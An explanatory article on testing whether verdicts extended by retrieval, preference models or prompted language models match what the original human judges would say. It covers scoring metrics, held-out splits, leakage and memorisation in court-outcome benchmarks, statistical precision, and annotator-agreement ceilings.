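# Testing whether judgments extended from decided cases match what the original judges would say

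## What is being measured, and against whose answers

People who face many similar decisions often settle some cases themselves and leave the rest to a rule, a subordinate or a machine. Moderators of an online forum rule on a few thousand comments, and software handles the millions that follow. Researchers ask volunteers which of two patients should receive a kidney, then fit a model that can choose between patients the volunteers never saw. The original judges are the people who decided the first cases; most studies call them annotators, raters or participants. An extended judgment is a verdict that some method derives for a new case from the cases those judges decided.

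Fidelity is the degree to which extended judgments match what the original judges say, or would say, about the same cases. It differs from correctness because if the judges are mistaken, a faithful extension will repeat their mistake. It also differs from consistency, which only requires the verdicts to fit one another.

Suppose a panel of 25 members of the public rules on what a chatbot may advise. Each case consists of a user's question and a draft reply. For example, a tenant asks whether to stop paying rent, and the draft sets out a specific plan and cites the relevant statute. Every member answers "allow" or "refuse". The panel decides 300 cases, and a system receives the answers to 240. The tester withholds the panel's answers to the other 60, called held-out cases, and compares them with the system's verdicts.

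The panel is invented, but *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes something similar. Feng, Chen and colleagues gathered 33 questions of the kind people bring to a legal-advice forum and asked 20 legal experts which details should affect the reply. GPT-4 then varied those details to write new versions of the questions. In the last step of the process, crowd workers rate several styles of reply, including an outright refusal and a specific answer that cites laws, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The ratings are meant to serve as precedents when an AI system answers a question nobody has rated.

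### Three ways to extend a judgment

One way to judge a new case is to look for precedents. Software turns the text of each case into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then finds the decided cases nearest to the new one and adopts their majority verdict. In Chen and Zhang (2025), *Case Law Grounding*, a person or a language model first discards the retrieved cases that do not apply.

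For a preference model, the modeller instead describes each case by a few features, such as whether the user faces a deadline or a child is involved, and an algorithm finds the weights that best reproduce the judges' past choices. When judges choose between two options, a standard form is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score *s* and sets the probability of choosing A over B to e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fitted models of this family to people's choices about who should get a kidney.

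The remaining method is to put decided cases and their verdicts into a language model's prompt and ask for the verdict on a new case. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this separately for each judge, using ten of that judge's earlier answers as examples. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest in which this system competed, which was on predicting the answers of judges who disagree. The two top-ranked teams both prompted a language model with each judge's past answers.

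### Why a good fit to the decided cases proves little

Any of these systems can look excellent on the 240 cases it received. When a retrieval system is tested on one of them, the nearest precedent is the case itself. A system that copies the nearest case's verdict will score 240 out of 240, however badly it would do on new cases. A system that takes a vote among several neighbours can still get a decided case wrong, but one of the votes is that case's own verdict.

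Preference models have a subtler version of the problem, because many different rules agree on the decided cases but disagree on others. Cousins and colleagues cite interviews in which some people considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. If every patient in the decided cases has either no dependents or one, a model that adds a fixed bonus per dependent fits those people's choices exactly as well as the yes-or-no rule does. For a patient with four dependents, however, the model adds four bonuses where the person would add one. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which also uses kidney choices, notes more generally that the best-fitting model may not be the one the participant uses, and that two different models can make the same predictions.

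A language model may do well on moral scenarios because it has seen them before. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares human and model ratings of such scenarios. On the original items, the two sets of ratings were nearly identical. The researchers then reworded the items so that the meaning changed while the wording stayed similar, and the correlation between people and models weakened considerably. GPT-4's ratings of the new versions correlated at 0.99 with its ratings of the old ones. These models are old, and newer ones may handle such changes better, but a tester still cannot assume that success on well-known items will carry over to unfamiliar ones. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem. They took dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum, had a language model retell them, and kept only the 7.2% that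 the model never flagged as coming from that forum.

The tester needs cases that the judges have decided and the system has not seen. The tester must also choose which of the judges' answers to score against.

### One judge, the majority or the spread

Suppose 15 of the 25 panel members answer "allow" to a held-out case and 10 answer "refuse". The tester could ask the system to predict one member's answer, the majority answer, or the spread of answers (60% to 40%). A system that outputs "allow" is right about the majority but wrong about ten members. If that output is treated as a prediction of the spread, it means 100% "allow", which is 40 percentage points too high.

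Which target matters depends on the use. An operator who needs a single policy for all users will care about the majority's answer. Someone building an assistant that decides on one person's behalf needs that person's answers. An operator who wants to send contested questions to a human needs the spread of answers, because only the spread shows which questions are contested.

Predicting roughly how a group of judges will divide was also easier than predicting each judge's answer, at least on one dataset in the contest, where judges had to say whether the reply in a short online exchange was ironic. For the spread of answers, Leonardelli and colleagues report a distance (the sum of the gaps between predicted and actual shares) of 0.422 for the best system and 0.518 for a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer pattern, an improvement of nearly a fifth. For individual judges' answers,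 the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time and the baseline 31.6%, and no other team beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. Predictions for individuals can still be used to predict the spread, and all three top teams did this by adding them up. The reverse isn't possible, because a spread doesn't show which judge gave which answer.

Two systems can also predict majority labels equally well but differ in how well they predict the spread of votes, and a test that uses only majority labels would miss that difference. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, used 1,482 tweets, each with votes from five people on whether it contains an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. They scored predictions of the majority label with F1, which balances how many of a system's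 detections are correct against how many of the real instances it detects. F1 stalled at around 0.67 for every model they fine-tuned. A model they trained to predict the distribution of votes did no worse on F1 and captured the judges' disagreement better.

Russo and colleagues tested how closely models match the spread of human judgments by comparing the share of people who judged an action acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that gave that verdict. GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points on dilemmas that split people almost evenly. Part of that increase is expected, because a system that always sides with the majority is off by 5 points when people split 95–5 and by 45 points when they split 55–45. But the models did often settle on a single verdict, usually "acceptable", in cases where people were divided.

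### Counting matches: accuracy and kappa

If the system's verdict matches the panel's majority on 48 of the 60 held-out cases, its accuracy is 80%. With so few cases the figure is rough, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 68% to 88%.

Whether 80% is impressive depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. Suppose the panel allows 42 of the 60 replies, which is 70%, and the system also allows 42. Two parties who each allowed 70% of replies at random, without reading any of them, would both allow 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both refuse 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. They would agree on 58% of cases by luck. Kappa is agreement corrected for that amount:

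kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The system in the example has a kappa of about 0.5. A system that allowed every reply would be 70% accurate but have a kappa of exactly 0. Real data can be similarly lopsided. By majority vote, 66.1% of the tweets in Pastor and Oostdijk's dataset contain no such argument, so a program that never detects one is right about two-thirds of the time.

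### Scoring ratings: correlation and absolute error

Many studies collect ratings rather than verdicts. Suppose the panel rates five replies for appropriateness from 1 to 5, and the system predicts the panel's average:

| Reply | Panel's average | System's prediction | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
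| E | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, from −1 to 1. Here it is 1, but the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap regardless of direction, is 2 points on a scale that spans only 4. If the operator allows any reply that scores 3 or more, only reply E passes on the panel's ratings, while all five pass on the system's predictions. Correlation is unaffected by a constant shift or by stretching, so a system that exaggerates every judgment in proportion also scores 1.

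Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes work led by Matthew Grizzard that compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions more favourably than people did, and bad ones more harshly.

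### Scoring the spread: cross-entropy

To be scored on the spread of the judges' answers, a system has to output a probability for each answer. The tester can score these probabilities by absolute error or by cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the answer each judge chose, averaged over the judges. The penalty is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. Lower scores are better, although even a perfect prediction scores above zero when the judges are split.

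Here are three invented systems on the case where 15 of the 25 members answered "allow", using natural logarithms:

| System | Probability of "allow" | Matches majority | Members matched | Absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | yes | 15 of 25 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Y | 99% | yes | 15 of 25 | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Z | 45% | no | 10 of 25 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

X and Y score the same on predicting the majority answer. Z gets the majority wrong but predicts the spread of answers clearly better than Y, because Y gave nearly all its probability to an answer that ten people rejected.

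The ranking of real systems also depends on the measure. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared 22 language models with 132 people on 20 dilemmas. They sorted human and model preferences into three bins (break the moral rule, keep it, or too close to call) and counted how often the bins matched. GPT-4o-Mini came first with 13 matches out of 20, and Llama-2-7B-Chat tied for last with 6. But Llama-2 had the best cross-entropy of the 22 models, 0.743, while GPT-4o-Mini had one of the worse scores, 2.801. Their mean absolute errors were nearly equal, at 0.252 and 0.273.

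Llama-2 ranked first because its predictions were hesitant, not because it understood people. Sauter and Schirmer attribute that hesitancy to noise, and the arithmetic supports them. If their figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a program that output 50% for every dilemma would have a cross-entropy of 0.693, better than every model in the study. Cross-entropy favours hedging on cases that divide people, and it penalises confident mistakes so heavily that a few can outweigh all the other predictions. The contest's organisers used it in earlier editions but dropped it in 2025. Leonardelli and colleagues cite findings that it behaves counterintuitively, and they instead scored systems by the distance between the predicted and actual shares.

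### Answers nobody has collected

The panel has already decided the 60 held-out cases, and the tester hides those answers from the system. But the system is meant to be used from case 301 onward, where the panel has given no answers. No test can directly observe what the judges would have said there, so every design measures something else instead. A score on the held-out cases is informative about case 301 only to the extent that case 301 resembles the first 300. The tester can also ask the judges whether they accept the system's verdict on case 301, but by then they have seen the verdict, which may influence their answer.

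What judges would say also depends on the conditions under which they answer and the form of the question. Sauter and Schirmer told their participants to go with their first intuition; the same people might answer differently after an hour's discussion. If the question allows only one answer, a panel member who finds both "allow" and "refuse" reasonable has to pick one, and the record then shows a firm preference that the member never had. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, measured how much this can worsen the choice of a model grader, meaning a language model that scores other systems' outputs. Across 11 rating tasks, graders chosen using forced single answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen when raters could mark every answer they found reasonable.

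Studies differ in who counts as the judges. In the 2025 contest, every judge in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the scores apply to known individuals. Chen and Zhang scored their method against the recorded decisions of Reddit communities and the ratings of demographic groups. The members of these groups can change, and a good score does not show that any particular member would agree with the method's answers.

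When a model's label differs from a person's, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the instructions may allow both answers, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Fidelity takes the judges as the standard, so a judge is wrong here only if they slipped and would answer differently on a second look. Matches are ambiguous too. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the majority verdict but gave weight to different considerations, such as harm, promises or desert. A system that reaches the panel's verdicts for different reasons may match it on all 60 held-out cases and still disagree with the panel on the first new case where the two sets of reasons support different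 verdicts.

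## Predicting withheld cases

The most direct way to measure fidelity is to test the system on held-out cases, as in the example of the panel. A full test has five steps:

1. Draw cases from the kind of traffic the system will handle, for instance a random sample of last month's questions to the chatbot.
2. Have the panel decide them all, and lock away some of the verdicts (60 of the 300 in the example).
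3. Let the method extend the remaining verdicts to the withheld cases.
4. Score the results against a target chosen in advance.
5. Run some much simpler methods on the same 60 cases and compare.

The lock matters because a developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps whichever scores best on the 60 has used the hidden verdicts to pick the prompt, so the winning score is partly luck. Developers usually avoid this by choosing between versions on a separate batch and using the test batch only once. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the compensation that the European Court of Human Rights awards, uses 70% of its judgments for training, 10% for choosing between versions and 20% for the final test.

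### What a score has to beat

The simplest baseline always gives the most common answer, which is right on 70% of the panel's cases. This kind of baseline can be hard to beat when predicting court decisions. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) reviews attempts to predict US Supreme Court decisions. The Court chooses most of its cases and tends to choose those with a plausible reason to overturn the lower court's ruling, so always guessing that the side bringing the appeal will win is right nearly 68% of the time. One well-known machine-learning model, tested on about 28,000 decisions, was right 70% of the time.

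Another baseline uses the written rules but none of the decided cases. If a language model predicts the withheld cases as well from the operator's policy on chatbot advice as from the panel's 240 verdicts, the verdicts have added nothing that the policy didn't already contain.

Another useful baseline is a plain vote of the nearest decided cases, with no check on whether they are relevant. A system that reads and weighs each precedent is worth the extra effort only if it beats this vote.

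### Precedents against written rules

Chen and Zhang compared precedents with written rules in five groups. Three were the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole (where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong). The task in these three was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment. The other two were groups of crowd workers who rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Both had seen toxic posts online, and one had also been the target of them.

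For each group, Chen and Zhang shuffled the data and took 10% as precedents and another 10% as test cases. Software retrieved the 15 precedents closest to each test case, and a decider, either a person or GPT-4 Turbo (a language model since superseded), marked which of them applied. The most common verdict among the marked precedents became the decision, and the closest precedent broke ties. In the comparison condition, deciders saw either the community's published guidelines or a list of rules for rating toxicity, and gave their own verdict.

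These are the gains in accuracy over written rules, in percentage points:

| Group | Human deciders | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole differs because its moderators are lenient and leave even ambiguous comments up.

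Binding precedents, where the cases participants marked settled the verdict, helped people in four groups. After marking the cases, each participant also gave their own verdict, which could depart from the precedents. In those four groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written rules, so showing people relevant past decisions was not enough unless the decisions were binding. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang did not test non-binding precedents with the language model.

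Accepting all 15 retrieved cases as precedents is equivalent to a nearest-case vote. Chen and Zhang plot that vote as a reference line, but their significance tests compare their method with written rules. The gains in the table are therefore good evidence that past decisions predict judgments better than guidelines do in these groups, but weaker evidence that selecting among the retrieved cases works better than taking a vote of all 15.

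A second line in the plot, the "oracle", shows the accuracy of an imaginary decider who always picks a precedent with the right verdict if the software has retrieved one. On a keep-or-remove question, this decider fails only when every retrieved case has the wrong verdict. That happens fairly often with one retrieved case and hardly ever with 15, so the line climbs to 100% as the software retrieves more. The oracle is the highest accuracy a decider could achieve with the retrieved cases. It doesn't show how far disagreement among the judges limits the score, because even if two moderators would have split over a comment, the oracle counts as correct for matching whichever verdict was recorded.

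### Whose answers counted as the truth

For the Reddit comments, the right answer was what the moderators had done, but the participants were people who said they frequented these communities. Chen and Zhang recruited them through advertisements. For toxicity, the right answer was the group's mean rating rounded to a whole number, which might not match any one person's rating. The original raters worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the new participants came from Prolific, another crowd-work site. The human half of the study therefore measures how well one set of people can reproduce another's decisions. This is a fair test of a method meant to guide substitutes, but it doesn't show how the original judges would have answered a second time.

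The appendix gives no figure for how often two moderators would agree on a comment, or for how much the mean rating would change with a different sample of raters. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether a better method could have avoided the remaining errors.

The human results also come from few cases. Chen and Zhang divided the test cases into batches of ten and collected human decisions on three batches for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and one for r/Coronavirus. The 23.3-point gain in r/Coronavirus therefore comes from ten comments. Chen and Zhang aimed for three people per batch in each condition. With 30 judgments per condition, 23.3 points is a difference of seven judgments. The p-value is 0.045, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

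### Random splits and near-duplicates

Chen and Zhang withheld cases at random. This is the easiest method, but it only measures how well the system does on cases like those already decided. That is the right thing to measure if next month's cases look like last month's.

Random splitting gives misleading results when the collection contains near-duplicates, such as the many versions of each question in Feng and colleagues' repository. A tenant with a two-month rent dispute may be in the test set while the same tenant with a three-month dispute is among the precedents. Copying the verdict of the nearest precedent then works very well, but the score is little evidence that the method can predict verdicts on new questions. Testers can avoid this by keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split.

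Real records have the same problem in less obvious forms. Zambrano's data consist of 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate, but these come from only 10,306 cases because a court rules separately on each child. The ruling on one sibling is likely to predict the ruling on another, so a tester should withhold either all of a family's rulings or none of them.

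### Withholding a whole topic

A harder test withholds an entire topic, such as every question about housing, and extends judgments to it from the other topics. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) shows how much the choice of what to withhold can matter. Its model learned from more than 12 million published survey results from about 40 countries. Given the national result for a question, it predicts how a group, such as women over 65, will answer. The error is the share of the group's predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result. Imam founded the company that develops the model, but the paper is unusually open about where the model fails.

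Imam compares the model with two simple alternatives. One assumes that the group answers exactly as the nation does. The other assumes that the gap between the group and the nation hasn't changed since the last survey.

| Test set | Imam's model | National result | Last gap carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 278 new questions, nearly all from familiar survey series | 4.49% | 5.56% | 5.54% |
| Later surveys, mostly repeating earlier questions | 4.58% | 5.06% | 4.05% |
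| A social attitudes survey outside the main training series | 8.15% | 7.95% | – |
| A transit operator's passenger survey | 6.07% | 5.73% | – |
| A study of attitudes to migration | 5.08% | 4.22% | – |

On new questions from familiar series, the model's error was 19% lower than that of the national result. On the three unfamiliar surveys, its adjustments made the predictions worse. The model seems to have learned how these groups answer certain surveys, but a tester who had used only the familiar series would have concluded that it had learned how they think.

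The second row shows why the choice of baseline matters. In that test, 85% of the data repeat questions from earlier surveys, and carrying forward each group's last known gap from the national result predicts better than the model does. The model does beat two other baselines, the national result itself and a statistical model based on each group's typical departures from it.

Models do not always transfer poorly to new material. On a sample of 1,000 results from the new questions, Anthropic's general-purpose models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had errors of 3.69% and 3.31%, compared with 4.68% for Imam's specialised model. The Claude models may have done better partly by remembering results from their training data, since most of the test surveys took place before the release of even the older model that Imam started from.

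In the panel example, an operator who later opens the chatbot to medical questions needs to run a new test on those questions, using new verdicts from the panel.

### Withholding by date or by judge

Splitting cases by date comes closest to real use, because the system learns from past cases and must predict later ones. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* does this, testing on the latest 2,897 judgments. Accuracy may drop on later cases because the judges changed their standards or because the cases changed. To help separate these causes, the benchmark divides the later judgments into two test sets, 1,000 that match the earlier cases in structure and 1,897 that are less familiar. If accuracy falls even on the matched cases, a change in the mix of cases is a less likely explanation.

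A tester can also withhold all the cases of one judge. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of 13 French judges who had each ruled on more than 300 children, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by the rest. The best individual models reached an F1 score of about 93%, against 83% for the general one, but did not generalize to other judges. This comparison probably overstates the individual models' advantage. Each judge's test set was a fifth of their rulings, only about 60 in the smallest case, and the best of 13 scores on small samples will be partly luck. Still, the individual models consistently did better with far less data, which suggests that these judges have stable individual habits and that a method trained on one judge's decisions may predict a colleague's poorly.

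### Courts as a testing ground

Courts look ideal for this kind of test. They publish thousands of real decisions with reasons, and usually with the names of the people who made them. (France is a partial exception: its law forbids using judges' names to predict their behaviour, so Zambrano worked with pseudonyms.)

However, the verdicts a model predicts often come from changing groups of judges. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) describes how the European Court of Human Rights sends cases covered by settled case law to committees of three judges. Others may go to chambers of seven, which decide by majority, and a few reach a Grand Chamber of 17. According to Zambrano's review, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted this court's decisions with 65% accuracy using only the judges' surnames, so part of a model's score may reflect who sat on the case.

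A more serious problem is that the description of a case may reveal the verdict. Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues (2025) argue in *AnnoCaseLaw* that many prediction tasks are unrealistic for this reason. In the most widely used dataset on the European Court of Human Rights, the "facts" come from the judgment itself, which the Court wrote after deciding the case and which naturally emphasizes the facts that mattered to the outcome. Sesodia and colleagues argue that a model given such a text is classifying a finished decision, which is easier than predicting one that has not yet been made.

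French judgments can contain even plainer clues. Zambrano points out that France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, introduces the appellant's argument with one stock phrase when it rejects an appeal and a slightly different one when it allows an appeal. Two models tested on these judgments scored 97% and 98.6%. A program could score that high by spotting the phrase, without learning anything about how the court decides. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) gives another example, a French task in which a single leftover category covers 52 of the 54 lower-court decisions. A model could label nearly all of those decisions correctly just by recognising the kind of court.

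Sesodia and colleagues built a stricter test from 471 American appeal cases about negligence. Law students marked which passages stated the facts, the earlier proceedings, the relevant precedents, the judge's application of the law, and the outcome. The researchers could then decide how much of each case a model saw before it predicted whether the court would affirm the earlier ruling, reverse it or do some of each. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the three outcomes and weighted by how common each one is:

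| What the model saw | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and earlier proceedings | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus precedents | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus the judge's application of the law | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The last row shows how much a leak can raise scores, with gains of about 20 points or more once the models could read the judge's reasoning. Precedents didn't help at all. This seems to contradict Chen and Zhang, but they supplied each past case in full with its verdict, while the appeal judgments mostly just cite their precedents. When Sesodia and colleagues asked two of the models what the cited cases were about, they could rarely say. All three models are well behind today's, so the low scores are weak evidence of what is now possible. The gap between the rows is more likely to hold for newer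 models.

### Verdicts the model may already know

Another drawback of published verdicts is that a language model may have been trained on them. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found in early experiments that models had memorised cases from the European Court of Human Rights, especially famous ones. They therefore used only decisions on freedom of expression published from April 2025. The dates still overlapped, because the training data for the model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, ran to the end of August 2025.

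On 22 of these cases, GPT-5.4 matched the Court's verdict 82% of the time with a basic prompt. It matched 77% when the researchers either spelled out the proper steps of legal analysis or gave it the Court's own guide to the subject. The Court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so even with facts taken from the finished judgments, the model's best result was only one case better than always answering "violation", and the other two results were no better. Older studies of this court that report about 79% often used datasets with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, where always giving the same answer scores 50%, so a similar accuracy there is a much larger improvement over that baseline.

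Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, dealt with both kinds of leak more thoroughly. They used the short summary that the Court's staff send to the parties before the decision, instead of facts from the judgment. They also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on 13 freedom of assembly cases that the Court decided after both models' training data ended. With only the summary, GPT-4o matched the Court in 77% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 64%. The paper reports no score for always answering "violation", so it is hard to know how good those figures are.

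Engel and colleagues also tested five newer model configurations whose training data could have included the verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every case right and Gemini 3 Pro only 38%, although the training data of both ran to January 2025. Possible exposure to the verdicts evidently doesn't guarantee a high score, but it does mean that a perfect score can't be taken as evidence of skill.

Adding material from the Court's guide to this area of law raised accuracy. In the most elaborate version, GPT-5 first turned the material into an outline of the questions to answer, and accuracy across all seven configurations rose by 23 points, to about 96%. The scores from the summary alone are safer evidence, because this version might have introduced knowledge of cases decided since late 2023. That knowledge could have come from the guide, which dates from 2025, or from GPT-5, whose training data ran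 to September 2024, although GPT-5 was instructed not to predict the outcome.

Testers can look for memorised verdicts in other ways, but none is conclusive. Sesodia and colleagues gave models the title and reference of a case and asked for a summary. Because the models usually failed, the researchers concluded that contamination was negligible. But a model might have learned a verdict that it can't recite on request. *Multi-Legal-Bench* compares models' accuracy on decisions from 2025 onward with their accuracy on decisions up to 2023. Every model was 0.3 to 3.0 points less accurate on the recent ones. If memorisation caused the drop, it should be larger for models with older training data than for models whose training covered both periods, but it wasn't. A change in the decisions is a more likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't rule out memorisation.

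The strictest approach is to use only verdicts newer than the model, but the newest models leave only a few months of usable decisions. Testers can use more decisions if they choose an older model, but they then learn less about what current systems can do. A private panel avoids this trade-off, because no model can have memorised the 25 members' verdicts if they have never appeared online or gone to a model's developer.

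### How precise is the score?

Suppose a system matches the panel on 80 of 100 held-out cases. Another 100 cases from the same source would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures how much the score typically varies from sample to sample, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

For an accuracy of 80% on 100 cases, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 72% to 88%. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the width, so the interval is 76% to 84% with 400 cases and 78% to 82% with 1,600. The study by Engel and colleagues used only 13 cases, so GPT-4o's 10 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 92%.

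Comparing a system with a baseline takes a slightly different calculation because both are tested on the same cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. Suppose the system gets 80 of 100 cases right and the nearest-case vote gets 74, with 16 that only the system gets right and 10 that only the vote gets right. The system leads by 6 points, but the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −4 to +16, so the system might be no better than the vote. Many published improvements over a baseline are about this size.

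### Why one judge's cases are not independent

All these formulas assume that the answers are independent, but answers from the same person usually aren't. If a system hasn't learned that one panel member refuses anything involving children, it will mispredict that member's answer in every such case, and ten of those errors provide little more information than one.

Suppose a tester scores predictions of each member's own answers and wants to know how the method would do for people like them. With 25 members and 60 held-out cases there are 1,500 answers, and at 80% accuracy the simple formula gives an interval of 78% to 82%. A standard correction divides the number of answers by

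1 + (m − 1) × r

where *m* is the number of answers per judge and *r* is the correlation between being right on one of a judge's answers and being right on another. Even with *r* at only 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95. The 1,500 answers are worth about 380 independent ones, and the interval doubles in width, to 76% to 84%. Adding more cases for the same 25 people soon stops helping much, and adding people helps more.

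This correction applies if the score is meant to describe people beyond these 25 members. If the tester cares only about these 25, they are not a sample, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of cases. Errors can still cluster by case, because an odd case can make the system mispredict all 25 members at once.

Testing the same cases repeatedly can make an accuracy estimate look much more precise than it is. In Engel and colleagues' study, the seven model configurations, given only the summary, were right 73% of the time over 819 recorded results. Treating those results as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval of 70% to 76%. But all 819 concern the same 13 cases. When the researchers grouped the results by case, the standard error rose to 7.8 points and the interval widened to about 58% to 88%.

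A tester can allow for such grouping by resampling whole groups. Imam's 278 new questions produced 114,729 results, each for one population group on one question. To get an interval, Imam drew questions at random with replacement, kept all the results for each question drawn, recalculated the average error, and repeated this 2,000 times. For the model with an error of 4.49%, the middle 95% of those averages runs from 3.78% to 5.52%. A tester who wants to generalise to other judges can resample people in the same way, drawing 25 members at a time and keeping all of each member's answers together.

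## How disagreement between judges limits the score

If 15 panel members allow a reply and 10 refuse it, a single verdict can match at most 15 of them. The ceiling is the best expected score that any predictor could reach on a given target, given how the judges vary. A system that matches individual members' answers 78% of the time can improve by at most 2 percentage points if the ceiling is 80%, but by up to 17 if the ceiling is 95%. A narrow interval around the system's score doesn't show how much room for improvement remains.

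### Deriving the ceiling

Take a yes-or-no case on which a share *p* of judges would say yes. Two judges picked at random both say yes with probability p² and both say no with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Now replace one of the judges with a predictor that knows *p* but not which judge it will face. Its best policy is always to give the more popular answer, which matches the judge with probability

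max(p, 1 − p)

The tester might instead score against the majority of five judges picked at random. The popular answer is then right whenever at least three of the five give it. Here are the figures for a test with equal numbers of unanimous, fairly clear and contested cases:

| Share of judges who say yes | Two judges agree | Best score against one judge | Best score against a majority of five |
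|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The best predictor always gives the more popular answer, while a judge sometimes holds the minority view, so the predictor matches a judge at least as often as a second judge would. To show this for any case, let *m* be the share of judges who give the more popular of the two answers. The best predictor matches a judge with probability *m*, and two judges agree with probability m × m + (1 − m) × (1 − m). Since *m* is at least as large as 1 − m, replacing the last factor with *m* cannot lower the total, and the result is m × m + (1 − m) × m = m. Two judges therefore agree with probability at most *m*, and with probability exactly *m* only when the judges are unanimous or evenly split.

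The average agreement between judges, *A*, is therefore the lowest value the ceiling against one judge could have. For yes-or-no cases, the ceiling also can't exceed (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2, which it reaches when the majority of judges is the same size in every case. For example, an agreement of 0.73 puts the ceiling between 0.73 and 0.84. A tester needs only two judges per case to estimate *A* and calculate this range.

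These formulas treat the judges as interchangeable members of a larger group. Adding judges per case raises the ceiling on predicting a majority, from 0.87 with five judges to 0.95 with 25 in the example, because the majority depends less on who happened to answer. If only the 25 panel members' judgments matter, their majority verdict on each case is fixed, and a system could in principle match all 60 verdicts. A system that predicts named members can also score above max(p, 1 − p), because it can learn who tends to dissent, but its score is limited by how reliably each member would repeat their own answer.

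### Systems that beat the judges' agreement

Many researchers have nevertheless treated agreement as the upper limit on the score. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović's main hypothesis was that agreement between annotators "approximates an upper bound" on a classifier's performance. The classifier came close to that level on three of their collections of posts and fell short on three others. Both results are consistent with the hypothesis, but classifiers that weren't very good yet could also have produced them.

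In 2017, Boguslav and Cohen looked for evidence that a system can't score higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. They had help from a professional search service and found none, but they did find 20 systems, across six papers, that scored above that level. Richie, Grover and Tsui describe this search in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022). Because people still believed in the limit, Richie and colleagues tried to settle the matter with simulations.

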